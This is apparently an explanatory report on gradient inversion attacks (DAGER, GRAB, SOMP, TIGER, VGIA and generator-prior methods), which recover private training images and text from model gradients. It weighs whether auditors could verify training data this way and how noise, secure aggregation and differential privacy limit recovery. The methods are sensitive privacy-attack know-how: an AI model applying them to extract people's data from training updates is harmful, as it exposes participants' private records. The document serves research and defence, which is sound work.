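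The study is also limited because it used one target image per setting, and the researchers picked the ImageNet photograph because it was easy to recover from Swin-T. They did not repeat the 2021 experiment with ResNet-50. The probe stopped being useful at full photograph size because its random steps were too weak to compete on any network. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusions to medical imaging, where small networks and low resolution are common and resemble the cases they found vulnerable. They did not study text and tabular data, servers that alter the model, or learned priors.

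The last omission matters because learned priors can make attacks much stronger. Valadi and colleagues point to GradViT, a 2022 method that used a second, pretrained network to help reconstruct full-size photographs from the gradients of vision transformers.

### Pictures that come from the prior

Total variation describes only how smooth an image is. A *generator* is a much richer prior. It is a network, trained on a large collection of pictures, that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, argue that a gradient alone is often not enough to reconstruct the data, and they use a generator to supply what is missing. The observer searches for the short list z whose image G(z) gives the best match:

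minimise the distance between g(G(z)) and g*

This search has far fewer unknowns than a search over every pixel, and nearly every candidate looks like a real picture. Jeon and colleagues also found that an observer without a suitable generator can learn one from the gradients that arrive during training.

However, the picture will look real whether or not it matches the training image. Guo and colleagues tested this by giving the method a generator trained on ImageNet and the correct labels, but replacing the real gradient with random noise. It still produced convincing pictures of the right kind of object, which must have come almost entirely from the labels and the generator. When they tried the same generator on a dataset unlike its training data, the results didn't even resemble the right kind of object.

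A picture of the right kind of object may be somewhat useful to an attacker who wants to know what someone photographed, but it could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose the gradient reveals the label "owl" and the generator draws a sharp, detailed owl. The auditor learns from the picture that the batch contained an owl, which the label already showed, but not which photograph the developer used. If the generated owl resembled a picture in a stock library, the auditor might accuse the developer of copying it.

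Researchers who reconstruct images from other incomplete measurements, such as blurred or partial data, have the same problem. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines a *hallucination* as meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction method adds and the measurement doesn't support. Some hallucinations are visible as odd artefacts, but others look plausible, and the researchers find those by comparing the reconstruction with the original image, which an auditor doesn't have.

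As a partial safeguard, an auditor could copy Guo and colleagues' control by running the same method on random noise and on gradients from unrelated images with the same label. The auditor would then disregard any detail that also appears in those results. This could expose a false match, but it wouldn't prove that the remaining details are right.

Other methods use learned knowledge but rely more on the gradient. One adjusts the generator's weights for each target. Guo and colleagues found that this method can recover actual pixels, but only from networks with sigmoid activations, which are now rare. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes another method for gradients from diffusion models, a common type of image generator. It narrows the search with a pretrained generator and then refines individual pixels. The survey reports near-perfect copies, but only for batches of one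 image.

A third approach trains a separate model to turn gradients into images, without any matching. *Learning to Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trains this model on gradients paired with the data that produced them. The paper reports that the attack breaks defences that had stopped earlier attacks, including compression, so the safety of compressed updates depends on which attack an observer uses. Guo and colleagues found that the method recovers pixels, though at low visual quality, and that it needs training data similar to the hidden images.

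*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) trains a model to reconstruct images from gradients. The model's structure mirrors the network under attack, working backwards through its layers, and its output can also serve as the starting image for ordinary gradient matching. Training the model requires pairs of images and gradients, which an attacker may have trouble getting. The paper assumes an attacker who can inject data through a hacked participant. An auditor with a checkpoint and the code could make as many pairs as needed by computing gradients for public images, but would still have to guess what kind of images the developer had used, and a wrong guess would bias the results.

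### Knowing when a reconstruction is right

In an experiment, researchers can compare a reconstruction with the original, but a real observer doesn't have the original. Tables of numbers are also harder to judge by eye than images, because an invented census record with a plausible age, income and occupation looks just like a real one.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifiable gradient inversion attack (VGIA), which identifies which records it has recovered correctly. The attack treats each record as a point in space and divides the space into thin parallel slices. For each slice, the server can compute a blend of the records inside it. An algebraic test, related to the span test, certifies when a slice contains exactly one record. The server can then recover that record exactly by division and work out its label or target value.

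If the records in a slice are linearly independent and a few technical conditions hold, the chance that the certificate passes a slice with two records as a slice with one is provably zero, apart from rounding errors. The method uses no generator, so it can't fill gaps with plausible inventions.

Diana and colleagues tested VGIA on fully connected networks with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. They used three tabular datasets (census records, house sales and smartphone motion readings) and one set of small colour images. In the main test, a participant held 2,048 census records and used all of them to compute every gradient. VGIA recovered every record within 11 rounds of training and certified them all by round 12, without producing any false records.

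An older method of the same type recovered records faster at first. After four rounds it had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones. An attacker had no way to tell them apart, so an auditor would be better off with fewer records and a certificate that each one is correct.

The guarantee weakens when conditions change. On the motion data, rounding errors prevented complete recovery. When participants trained for several steps before reporting back, the method recovered between about 260 and 860 of 1,024 census records. It also produced false records, in one setting about 180 alongside 800 real ones.

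VGIA also depends on a server that chooses the model's weights and sends them to participants who don't check them, so a passive observer can't use it. The nearest passive equivalent is SPEAR. According to Diana and colleagues, an observer can verify SPEAR's exact reconstructions with high probability, but only when the batch is smaller than the number of inputs. This condition is realistic for small batches of images but rarely for tables, which may have only a dozen or so columns.

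A developer could in principle agree to run its data through weights that an auditor supplies. These rounds would be separate from the real training run, because the chosen weights would be useless for anything else. The certificate would show that a record was in the data used for those rounds, but a developer could leave out any record it wanted to hide.

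## How much text can be recovered from a language model's gradients?

Passive observers mostly fail to recover even one photograph from the gradients of a modern image network, but they have done much better with text. In 2024, researchers recovered batches of 128 short sentences almost word for word from the gradients of LLaMA-2 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. Their method worked because text is built from a fixed list of tokens, a property that had made earlier methods fail.

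### Why gradient matching failed on text

A model's *vocabulary* is the list of tokens it can read. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. A model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an *embedding*, a list of numbers. The length of each embedding is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B.

Gradient matching works by making small changes to a guess. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but a token such as "cat" can only be replaced with a different token. Researchers therefore adjusted the embeddings and, at the end, converted each one to the token with the nearest embedding, which was often the wrong token. Trying every possible text is infeasible, because even ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary can form about 10⁴⁷ sequences.

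Word order was also hard to recover. A model usually combines each token's embedding with information about its position, but Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* that the token embedding dominates. A search can therefore find the right words but put them in the wrong order.

TAG (Deng and colleagues, 2021), an early method for recovering text, uses ordinary gradient matching but adds the absolute differences between gradient entries to the usual squared differences when measuring distance. LAMP (Balunović and colleagues, 2022) alternates between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the words. It favours arrangements that fit the gradient and to which a separate language model assigns high probability.

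Researchers usually score the results with ROUGE, which compares the recovered text with the original. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 measures how many pairs of neighbouring words they share. Both are scored out of 100. The table shows the scores *DAGER* reports for TAG and LAMP on CoLA, a collection of sentences typically four to nine words long. BERT is an older Google model, often used for classifying text.

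| Model and method | One sentence: ROUGE-1 | One sentence: ROUGE-2 | Eight sentences: ROUGE-1 | Eight sentences: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, TAG | 7.0 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, LAMP | 73.3 | 43.3 | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| BERT, TAG | 78.9 | 10.3 | 45.9 | 3.9 |
| BERT, LAMP | 89.6 | 51.9 | 52.9 | 13.1 |

TAG recovered most of the words in a single sentence from BERT's gradients, but almost none of the adjacent word pairs. LAMP was better at word order, but its output was still garbled. It reconstructed a sentence about Sarah devouring cakes in the kitchen as "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

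LAMP also assumes that the observer knows the labels. In next-token training, the labels are the text itself, so an observer who knew them would already have the text.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

Just as an observer in the taxi example could reject a ride with 0.8 bags, an observer of text can reject any embedding that isn't in the model's table. Petrov and colleagues built DAGER on this idea. They test only the embeddings that correspond to real tokens, rather than searching all possible lists of numbers.

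GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 are *transformers*, which pass the embeddings through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an *attention layer*, which updates each token's list of numbers using the other tokens' lists. The attention layer starts with ordinary linear layers, so the span test works on them as long as the batch contains fewer tokens than the hidden dimension.

DAGER applies the test in two stages:

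1. At the first attention layer, the tokens have not yet exchanged any information. The observer computes the input that each token in the vocabulary would produce at each position, and keeps the tokens that pass.
2. At the second attention layer, each input also depends on the earlier tokens in the text. The observer takes a surviving first token, adds each possible second token in turn, runs the pair through the first block and keeps the pairs that pass. The observer then adds a third token, and continues until no text can grow any longer.

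Suppose a batch contains "Dogs chase cats" and "Children eat apples". In the first stage, "Dogs" and "Children" pass at the first position, and "chase" and "eat" at the second. In the second stage, "Dogs chase" passes, but "Dogs eat" fails because neither sentence begins that way.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate the two stages with a GPT-2 batch of 32 texts containing 391 tokens in total. The first stage cut the possible opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second narrowed them to exactly the 32 correct ones. So a token that passes only the first stage may not have been in the batch.

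The second stage is fast because these models use *causal attention*, in which a token uses information only from the tokens before it. The result for "Dogs chase" is the same whatever comes next, so the observer can check the beginning of a text without knowing the rest. If 32 texts have 12 tokens each and the first stage leaves 32 candidates at every position, the observer needs about 11,000 checks, compared with about 10¹⁸ to test every complete combination.

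BERT is an *encoder*, a model in which each token takes in information from the whole text, including later tokens, so the observer can't check the beginning of a sentence on its own and has to test complete sentences. Petrov and colleagues narrowed this search by working out the length of each sentence, recovering the shortest first and removing its tokens from the candidates. They also stopped after 10 million combinations. DAGER recovered single sentences perfectly from BERT, but its ROUGE-1 score fell to 37 with eight sentences from film reviews.

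DAGER doesn't need the labels, the lengths of the texts or any knowledge of what ordinary writing looks like. It therefore has no tendency to fill gaps with plausible phrases, which makes its output better evidence than a picture from an image generator. When the model is being trained to predict the next token, DAGER misses the last token of each text, because the model only has to predict that token and never receives it as input.

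The embedding table's gradient can leak text even more directly. Feng and colleagues note that it has non-zero rows for the tokens in the batch, so an observer may be able to read off which tokens were there. Participants can prevent this by keeping the table fixed during training, but that doesn't stop DAGER, which doesn't use this part of the gradient.

### From near-perfect recovery to nothing

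The model's hidden dimension limits how much text DAGER can recover. The next table shows DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores for three sets of short texts. SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes contain sentences from film reviews.

| Texts | Typical length in words | GPT-2, 32 texts | GPT-2, 64 texts | GPT-2, 128 texts | LLaMA-2 7B, 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 4–9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 99.5 |
| SST-2 | 4–13 | 100.0 | 92.9 | 13.7 | 98.2 |
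| Rotten Tomatoes | 10–27 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

With 64 Rotten Tomatoes sentences, the batch usually contains more tokens than GPT-2's hidden dimension of 768. Every token then passes the span test, and recovery collapses. Even 128 of these sentences usually contain fewer tokens than LLaMA-2's hidden dimension of 4,096. The larger model therefore leaks more, whereas greater depth made recovery harder in image networks.

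Some text can still be recovered when the gradient spans the whole space, because Petrov and colleagues discard the gradient's weakest directions so that the test can still reject some tokens. Without this step, the score of 30.3 in the table would have been zero.

DAGER scored almost the same on GPT-2 after two passes of fine-tuning as before. It also perfectly recovered a 512-token passage of a court document from GPT-2's gradients, while LAMP scored 10 on the same passage. The passage was the only text in its batch, so it stayed within the limit.

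DAGER was also fairly quick. Petrov and colleagues timed 100 batches in each setting. On GPT-2, a batch of eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences took about two minutes, compared with about 40 minutes for LAMP. On LLaMA-2, the average time for 128 texts ranged from 1.6 hours for CoLA to 5.2 hours for Rotten Tomatoes, using a single data-centre graphics card. Encoders took much longer for their size. On BERT, eight Rotten Tomatoes sentences took about two hours, while a single sentence took a few seconds.

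### Several training steps and small sets of weights

A checkpoint usually comes after many training steps, so an auditor would need to know whether the span test still works after more than one. Petrov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with 16 Rotten Tomatoes sentences. The participant split the sentences into groups of four, went through all 16 ten times and sent only the total change in the weights. After 40 steps, DAGER still scored 95. Doubling the number of passes made no clear difference, but raising the learning rate fivefold lowered the score to 84.

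The method works because every pass uses the same sentences. The embeddings that enter the first attention layer stay the same, so the gradients from all 40 steps span the same space. The inputs to the second layer change as the weights change, but only slightly when the learning rate is low. An auditor comparing two checkpoints from a large run would face new text at every step, and that text would soon use up the available dimensions. The method also requires each update to subtract a multiple of the gradient from the weights. AdamW rescales every entry of the gradient separately, so the total change may no longer lie in the space that the inputs span.

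*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is a common way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. The developer leaves a large weight matrix unchanged, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to it. The update's *rank* is the number of columns in the first thin matrix. DAGER can use the gradient of that matrix, but only if the batch has fewer tokens than the rank, which is usually far smaller than the hidden dimension.

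Petrov and colleagues used LoRA with a rank of 256 on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights and scored about 95. They trained the model for three passes before the attack, because one of the LoRA matrices starts at zero and the earliest gradients contain less information. A rank of 256 is high, and *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank of 8 as the default. At that rank, DAGER's span test could handle at most seven tokens, so an auditor may recover far less text from LoRA gradients than Petrov and colleagues' result suggests.

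### Recovering text when the training is less convenient

Many of the early experiments switched off *dropout*, which disables random neurons at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too much on any of them. When dropout is on, an observer doesn't know which neurons were disabled, so even the correct text can produce a gradient that doesn't match the observed one.

Feng, Chegne and colleagues developed GRAB for this situation and first presented it at a conference in October 2024. GRAB searches for the disabled neurons and the text at the same time. It then tries the recovered words in different positions, keeping several of the best arrangements at each stage. It can also add blank tokens to the end of a sentence, so the observer doesn't need to know each sentence's length.

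The tests of GRAB used BERT and RoBERTa, a related encoder, with dropout on and the embedding table fixed. For single CoLA sentences on the standard BERT model, GRAB scored 88 on ROUGE-1 and 64 on ROUGE-2, while the better version of LAMP scored 76 and 36. With 32 sentences, GRAB's scores fell to 55 and 27. Withholding the labels and sentence lengths from GRAB made little difference. The search for neurons disabled by dropout mattered most on the large version of RoBERTa, where it raised ROUGE-1 from 7 to 74.

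Many of GRAB's mistakes are in word order. For example, it recovered "was the child running to the car?" as "was running to the car the child?". An auditor who had the original sentence could easily recognise the recovered version.

Feng and colleagues also tested GRAB when a participant sets most of the gradient's entries to zero. With 99 percent of the entries zeroed, one version of GRAB still scored 67 on ROUGE-1. The compression in the Covenant-72B run removed a similar share, so compression alone may not protect text. But each upload in that run covered millions of tokens, while GRAB was recovering short sentences.

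### When long documents mix

A batch of several long documents is harder to recover than one long document or several short sentences. DAGER may join the beginning of one document to the middle of another, or repeat a phrase that fits. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) try to separate the documents by checking whole candidate texts against the gradient.

The SOMP method starts with the attention layer, which is divided into parts called *heads*. Each head has its own slice of the gradient, and SOMP searches for tokens that fit several slices well. It then builds many candidate texts from these tokens, favouring those that fit the second attention layer and read fluently. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and searches for a small set whose weighted sum matches the observed gradient. It builds this set one text at a time, starting with the best match, then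 repeatedly subtracting the contribution of the texts chosen so far and adding the candidate that best explains what remains.

Li and Li tested SOMP on GPT-2, GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-8B, which range from about 0.1 to 8 billion weights. They used IMDb film reviews, cut to at most 512 tokens. On GPT-J-6B, both SOMP and DAGER scored above 99 on ROUGE-1 with a single review. With eight reviews, SOMP scored 88 on ROUGE-1 and 74 on ROUGE-2, compared with 69 and 39 for DAGER. With 16 reviews, they report 76 for SOMP and 32 for DAGER. They label these two scores ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. However, most of the scores under that label for smaller batches appear elsewhere in the paper as ROUGE-2.

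On Qwen3-8B, SOMP's scores for 16 reviews ranged from 73 in French to 84 in Chinese, without any adjustment for the language. Li and Li report that SOMP recovers some meaningful text even from batches of 128 reviews. It was faster than DAGER on long texts when it kept few candidates. A batch of 16 reviews on GPT-2 took about 11 minutes on a consumer graphics card, compared with 19 minutes for DAGER.

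The comparison with DAGER is hard to interpret. Li and Li report a DAGER score of 68 for eight reviews on GPT-2. Eight reviews of ordinary length would far exceed the 768-token limit, and in Petrov and colleagues' own experiments, DAGER scored at most about 30 on GPT-2 in the settings where batches usually exceeded that limit. The two teams may have prepared the texts or run the method differently.

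SOMP selects for fluent text, which also makes its mistakes harder to notice. One reviewer wrote "I cannot stay indifferent to Lars van Trier's films", and SOMP recovered "different" instead of "indifferent". The reconstruction would get a high ROUGE score, but an auditor who quoted it would misquote the reviewer. Checking each candidate's gradient helps to choose between them, but it can't recover a text that isn't a candidate.

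### Noise and rounding

DAGER's pass-or-fail test is sensitive to small errors, because noise moves the space that the gradient spans and can leave a true token outside the permitted distance. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues replace the test with a search. They start with a random embedding, gradually move it closer to the space, and then choose the nearest token in the vocabulary. The search uses the first 15 layers together so that an error in one matters less.

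For models with causal attention, TIGER still works through a text one token at a time. It tries 500 starting points for each token and adjusts each one up to 3,000 times. It also pushes the first tokens of different texts apart, because otherwise several searches may find the same text. The observer must know how many texts there are and how long each is, but doesn't need the labels.

Kalikman and colleagues tested this version on Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with about 4 billion weights, using ten batches of 16-token Wikipedia passages in each setting. They added a random number to every entry of the gradient, and σ in the table is the typical size of that number. The scores are ROUGE-1.

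| Noise (σ) | 1 text | 2 texts | 4 texts | 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 49.6 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

DAGER scored between 86 and 94 without noise and zero with any of these noise levels. The zeros may understate what DAGER can do, because Kalikman and colleagues appear to have used the ordinary version rather than the one Petrov and colleagues had adapted to noise by averaging the distances over several layers. On GPT-2, the adapted version scored 74 with the weakest noise and 21 with noise ten times stronger. TIGER's advantage is still large, but part of it may come from being compared with the ordinary version.

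The lowest scores in the table may be weak evidence that text was recovered. In a separate test on an encoder, LAMP scored 23 on a batch of 16 texts while recovering little of their content, probably because common words match by chance. An auditor should assume that a score of around 20 could also come from such matches.

TIGER also works on rounded gradients. Many developers train with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones to save memory. When Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, TIGER's score for four texts fell only from 99 to 95, while DAGER's fell to zero. Petrov and colleagues had reported scores above 99 for DAGER on 16-bit Llama models, so the effect may depend on the model, the exact format or the threshold for passing the test.

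On EmbeddingGemma, an encoder with 300 million weights, TIGER searches for the whole batch at once. It scored 91 on a single text and 60 on a batch of 16, far above LAMP. But with the weakest noise, its score on a single text fell to 48, and on 16 texts it did no better than LAMP. The search can't build on a correct beginning, so it has much less information to guide it.

The beginning of a passage helps recovery in causal models too. With moderate noise, TIGER scored 91 on one 128-token passage but only 40 on eight 16-token passages, which have the same total length. An auditor would therefore have a better chance of recovering text from one long document than from many short ones.

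The noise in *TIGER*'s tests was much too weak for a meaningful differential privacy guarantee, although the abstract describes them as recovery from training protected by differential privacy. Kalikman and colleagues added noise but didn't limit the length of each example's gradient, which the guarantee also requires. They found that Gemma's accuracy on a question-answering task hardly fell until the noise level, σ, passed 0.01. A participant could therefore have added about ten times as much noise as in their strongest test with little loss of accuracy.

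Feng, Chegne and colleagues did limit the gradients, and they calculated the resulting privacy guarantee for a BERT classifier. The strength of such a guarantee is usually given as *epsilon*. Smaller values mean better protection, and researchers generally look for about 10 or less. At a noise level of 0.001, epsilon was about 11 billion. At 0.05 it was still about 2.4 million, and the classifier had already become much less accurate. The two teams' noise levels aren't directly comparable, but TIGER's results don't show that text can be recovered under a strong guarantee.

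A participant can also change the text before training. Feng, Ma and colleagues replace each token with one that has a similar embedding but an unrelated meaning, choosing replacements that keep the model's internal values close to those produced by the original text. The strongest attacks then recovered fewer than 2 percent of the original tokens, and the fine-tuned models remained useful. A developer could use the same method to hide data from an auditor, because even a perfect reconstruction would return the replacement tokens.

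### Small batches and known weights

The experiments with DAGER, GRAB, SOMP and TIGER all use batches sized for fine-tuning. The largest batches had 128 texts, and DAGER's near-perfect results on LLaMA-2 involved at most a few thousand tokens, while a pretraining batch usually holds millions. Feng and colleagues note in both of their papers that "training" a language model in this field usually means fine-tuning a published one.

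In all of these attacks, the observer also has the weights that produced the gradient. DAGER and TIGER run candidate text through the model's layers, and GRAB and SOMP use the weights to compute the gradients that candidate text would produce. A federated learning server has both the weights and the gradient, but an auditor would need the developer to save both from the same training step.

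## What would it take to read the gradients of a full training run?

A pretraining step combines far more text into one gradient than any of these methods has separated. Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, with 491,520 tokens in every batch. The span test's token limit is the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 for this model, so each batch was 640 times the limit.

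### Larger models also use larger batches

A larger hidden dimension lets the span test separate more tokens, but developers also train larger models on larger batches. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the settings for two openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion weights. The table shows the same calculation for both models and for a single participant in the Covenant-72B run. A *sequence* is a stretch of text that the model processes as one piece, and a batch contains many sequences.

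| Run | Hidden dimension | Tokens per step | Tokens per step ÷ hidden dimension | Tokens per sequence | Tokens per sequence ÷ hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 491,520 | 640 | 1,024 | 1.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4,096 | 4,194,304 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5,120 | 8,388,608 | 1,638 | 8,192 | 1.6 |
| Covenant-72B, one participant | 8,192 | 393,216 | 48 | 2,048 | 0.25 |

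The GPT-2 row assumes sequences of the model's maximum length. The gap is wider for the 7B Olmo model than for GPT-2, even though Olmo has more than 50 times as many weights. Olmo's larger weight matrices don't close the gap because the shorter side of a matrix limits how many inputs its gradient can separate, and inside a transformer's blocks that side is normally no longer than the hidden dimension.

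The gradient may still contain the information even though the span test fails. The 7B model's gradient has about 1,700 numbers for every token in the batch, and Wang and colleagues showed that a gradient can in principle determine its batch. But their efficient method covers only very small batches.

For gradient matching, Guo and colleagues derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size. For a batch 512 times as large, the limit is about 23 times as high. This is weak evidence about a real run, because they assume that the function being minimized has a single lowest point and that the search can't get stuck anywhere else. The actual error could also be small even when the upper limit is high.

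### Catching gradients before the average

Developers spread each batch over many graphics cards. The main stage of the 7B Olmo run used 512 cards and 512 sequences per batch, or one sequence per card. Each card computes a gradient for its own sequence, and the cards then average these gradients.

A gradient taken from a single card would avoid most of the mixing, but the span test still wouldn't work, because even one full-length sequence has more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. This is true of the 7B model, the 32B model and GPT-2. For the 7B model, a sequence has twice as many tokens as the hidden dimension. In the last stage of pretraining, the Olmo models used sequences of 65,536 tokens, which is 16 times the 7B model's hidden dimension.

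Covenant-72B is the exception in the table, because its sequences are only a quarter as long as its hidden dimension. If someone had the gradient of one such sequence, the search would be manageable, with at most 2,048 different tokens to try at each of 2,048 positions, or about 4 million checks. The sequence would be four times as long as the 512 tokens that *DAGER* reports recovering.

Even when the span test fails, the embedding table's gradient may still show which tokens a single sequence contained. A list of the tokens in an 8,192-token passage would often reveal its subject, though not its wording. A batch of millions of tokens contains most of the vocabulary, so the list reveals little about the batch. The list is also useless for models that use the same table for input and output, such as Covenant-72B, because training adjusts every row of that table at every step.

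Capturing these gradients would require changing the training code. In the Olmo team's form of training, the cards normally combine their gradients for each part of the model soon after computing them, and each card then keeps only a slice of the result. The added code would have to copy each card's gradient before the cards combined them.

But at that moment the card also has the text in its memory. DAGER uses only the gradients of two weight matrices, which for the 7B model take up 134 megabytes per sequence. The sequence itself takes up 33 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token. Anyone who can run code on the card could save the tokens instead, using about 1/4,000 of the storage.

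Single-card gradients would therefore be most useful to an inspector who can't see inside the machines, perhaps one who taps the cables between them. But the 7B run divided its cards into groups of eight, and each machine in the cluster had eight cards. If each group was in one machine, the gradients that left it were probably already sums over eight sequences, whose total number of tokens was 16 times the hidden dimension.

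### What a gradient log would cost

In Choi and colleagues' run, one averaged gradient takes up 496 megabytes at 4 bytes per number, so a log of all 18,000 gradients would fill about 9 terabytes. The run's 8.8 billion tokens fill less than 18 gigabytes at 2 bytes each, so the log would be about 500 times as large as the text.

The ratio is worse for the 7B Olmo model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the model's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens at 23.7 terabytes, at 4 bytes per token. The run took about 1.4 million steps, and each gradient fills about 28 gigabytes, so the full log would be about 40 petabytes, or 1,700 times the text. A step took roughly one second, so the storage system would have to write about 26 gigabytes per second for more than two weeks. Keeping every card's gradient separately would multiply the total by 512, to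 about 20 exabytes.

A cooperative developer can therefore hand over the data much more easily than the gradients. Gradients are mainly useful for checking whether the developer is telling the truth, and the auditor needs only a sample for that. The gradients from 100 randomly chosen steps of the Olmo run would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single disk.

Checking a declaration also takes much less computation than reconstructing the data. An auditor who has the weights at a chosen step and the batch the developer declares can compute the gradient and compare it with the recorded one. At the speed of the original run, this would take one card about nine minutes. Reconstructing the same batch with DAGER would first require splitting its gradient into at least 1,024 pieces, which the averaged gradient doesn't allow. Even if it did, the work would take one card more than 5,000 hours, assuming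 each piece took the 5.2 hours DAGER needed for its slowest batches on a model of the same width.

### What the optimiser does to the signal

With plain gradient descent, an auditor can easily match a recorded gradient to a change in the weights, because the change is the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, but matching them is harder with AdamW.

Lidin and colleagues used a common setting for AdamW's running average of gradients in the Covenant-72B run:

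new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × current gradient

The current batch contributes a tenth of AdamW's running average of gradients, and the last ten batches contribute about 65 percent. AdamW then divides each entry of the average by a measure of how large that entry's gradients have recently been. It also shrinks the weights slightly, but an auditor who knows the settings can subtract that effect.

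In the taxi model, the first ride's gradient was (−24, −8), and its 3-to-1 ratio revealed that the passenger rode 3 kilometres with one bag. AdamW has no earlier gradients on its first step, so it divides each entry by its own size, which leaves (−1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.01, both weights rise by 0.01 and the ratio disappears. In later steps the divisors depend on earlier batches, so the distortion is more complicated. In a large matrix, this distortion generally prevents the span test from working.

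An auditor who has the optimiser's running averages can undo this. If an entry of the average was 0.40 before a step and 0.50 after it, the current gradient was (0.50 − 0.9 × 0.40) ÷ 0.1 = 1.4. The auditor can therefore calculate a step's gradient from two full copies of the training state saved one step apart, although the calculation magnifies rounding errors about tenfold. A single full copy contains a blend of recent gradients, so an auditor who arrives after training may still find some gradient information. In a pretraining run, the blend covers tens of millions of tokens, but in a small fine-tuning run, the latest batches might have few enough tokens for the span test. The test can be used on the average because the average is a sum of gradients that AdamW hasn't yet divided.

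Developers rarely save the weights from two consecutive steps. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so the change between two checkpoints reflects 491.5 million tokens, or 640,000 times GPT-2's hidden dimension. The weights changed at every step in between, and an observer would need those intermediate weights, which no longer exist, to test a candidate passage. Guo and colleagues found that images gain some protection against gradient matching when participants train for several steps before sharing an update. Those participants trained for far fewer steps than the number between two pretraining checkpoints.

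### Secure aggregation

In federated learning, participants can hide their individual gradients with *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total to the server. In a simple version, pairs of participants mask their gradients with agreed random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the gradients together.

Suppose two taxi companies hold one ride each, with gradients (−24, −8) and (2, 4), and secretly agree on the mask (100, −30). The first company adds the mask to its gradient and sends (76, −38). The second subtracts the mask and sends (−98, 34). Neither message alone reveals the ride behind it, but the two add up to (−22, −4), the correct total of the two gradients.

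Secure aggregation adds no noise to the total, so its protection against reconstruction depends on how much data goes into the sum. Ten participants who each use 400 tokens have 4,000 in total, which is below the 4,096 limit for LLaMA-2 7B, so an observer could in principle still recover all the texts without knowing who sent which. An eleventh participant would bring the total to 4,400, which is over the limit. *TIGER* did not test secure aggregation, so its experiments don't show how well a more robust attack would do near that limit.

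Ordinary averaging inside a company's data centre mixes the gradients just as thoroughly. The company can inspect each card's gradient before averaging, but an outsider who sees only the average can't.

### How much can differential privacy rule out?

Differential privacy limits what any method can recover, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The limit follows from the definition. Suppose an observer knows every training example except one, and would guess the missing one correctly with probability p before seeing any gradients. After seeing them, the observer's chance of naming it exactly is at most

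e^ε × p + δ

Here ε is epsilon, and δ is a very small allowance for failure, which the following figures ignore.

Suppose the missing example is one of a million equally likely sentences. With an epsilon of 3, the chance of recovering it rises from one in a million to at most one in 50,000. With an epsilon of 10, the limit is about one in 45. Above an epsilon of roughly 14, the limit exceeds 100 percent and no longer restricts recovery. If the example is harder to guess, a weaker guarantee can still prevent exact recovery. For ten random GPT-2 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences, so the limit would stay below 100 percent up to an epsilon of about 108. Real sentences are much easier to predict, so their threshold would be lower.

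Differential privacy's guarantee covers one example at a time. If the same sentence appears in five examples, epsilon is effectively multiplied by five, so a value of 3 becomes 15 and the limit in the million-sentence case disappears. Differential privacy could therefore stop an auditor from confirming that a developer used a particular article once, but still leave detectable traces of an article that appears many times or of thousands of documents on one subject.

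Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, give a different kind of limit. Instead of the chance of an exact match, they estimate how far a reconstruction must be from the original. With high probability, the distance is at least roughly

a × σ × √m ÷ L

Here a is the maximum length of an example's gradient, σ is the noise level relative to that length, m is the number of weights, and L is how sharply the gradient can change when the input changes. The formula uses √m because every weight receives its own noise. For GPT-2's 124 million weights, √m is about 11,100. If the maximum gradient length is 1 and the noise is only 0.001 per entry, the full noise vector is about 11 times as long as the longest allowed gradient.

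The protection is weaker than this limit suggests, because the limit applies only to an observer who looks for an input whose gradient matches the noisy one exactly. The proof also assumes that every possible list of m numbers is the gradient of some input, which can't be true when the gradient has far more entries than the input. A better method can ignore most of the noise. In its strongest test, *TIGER* recovered most of a single short text even though the noise across all the weights had a total length of around 60.

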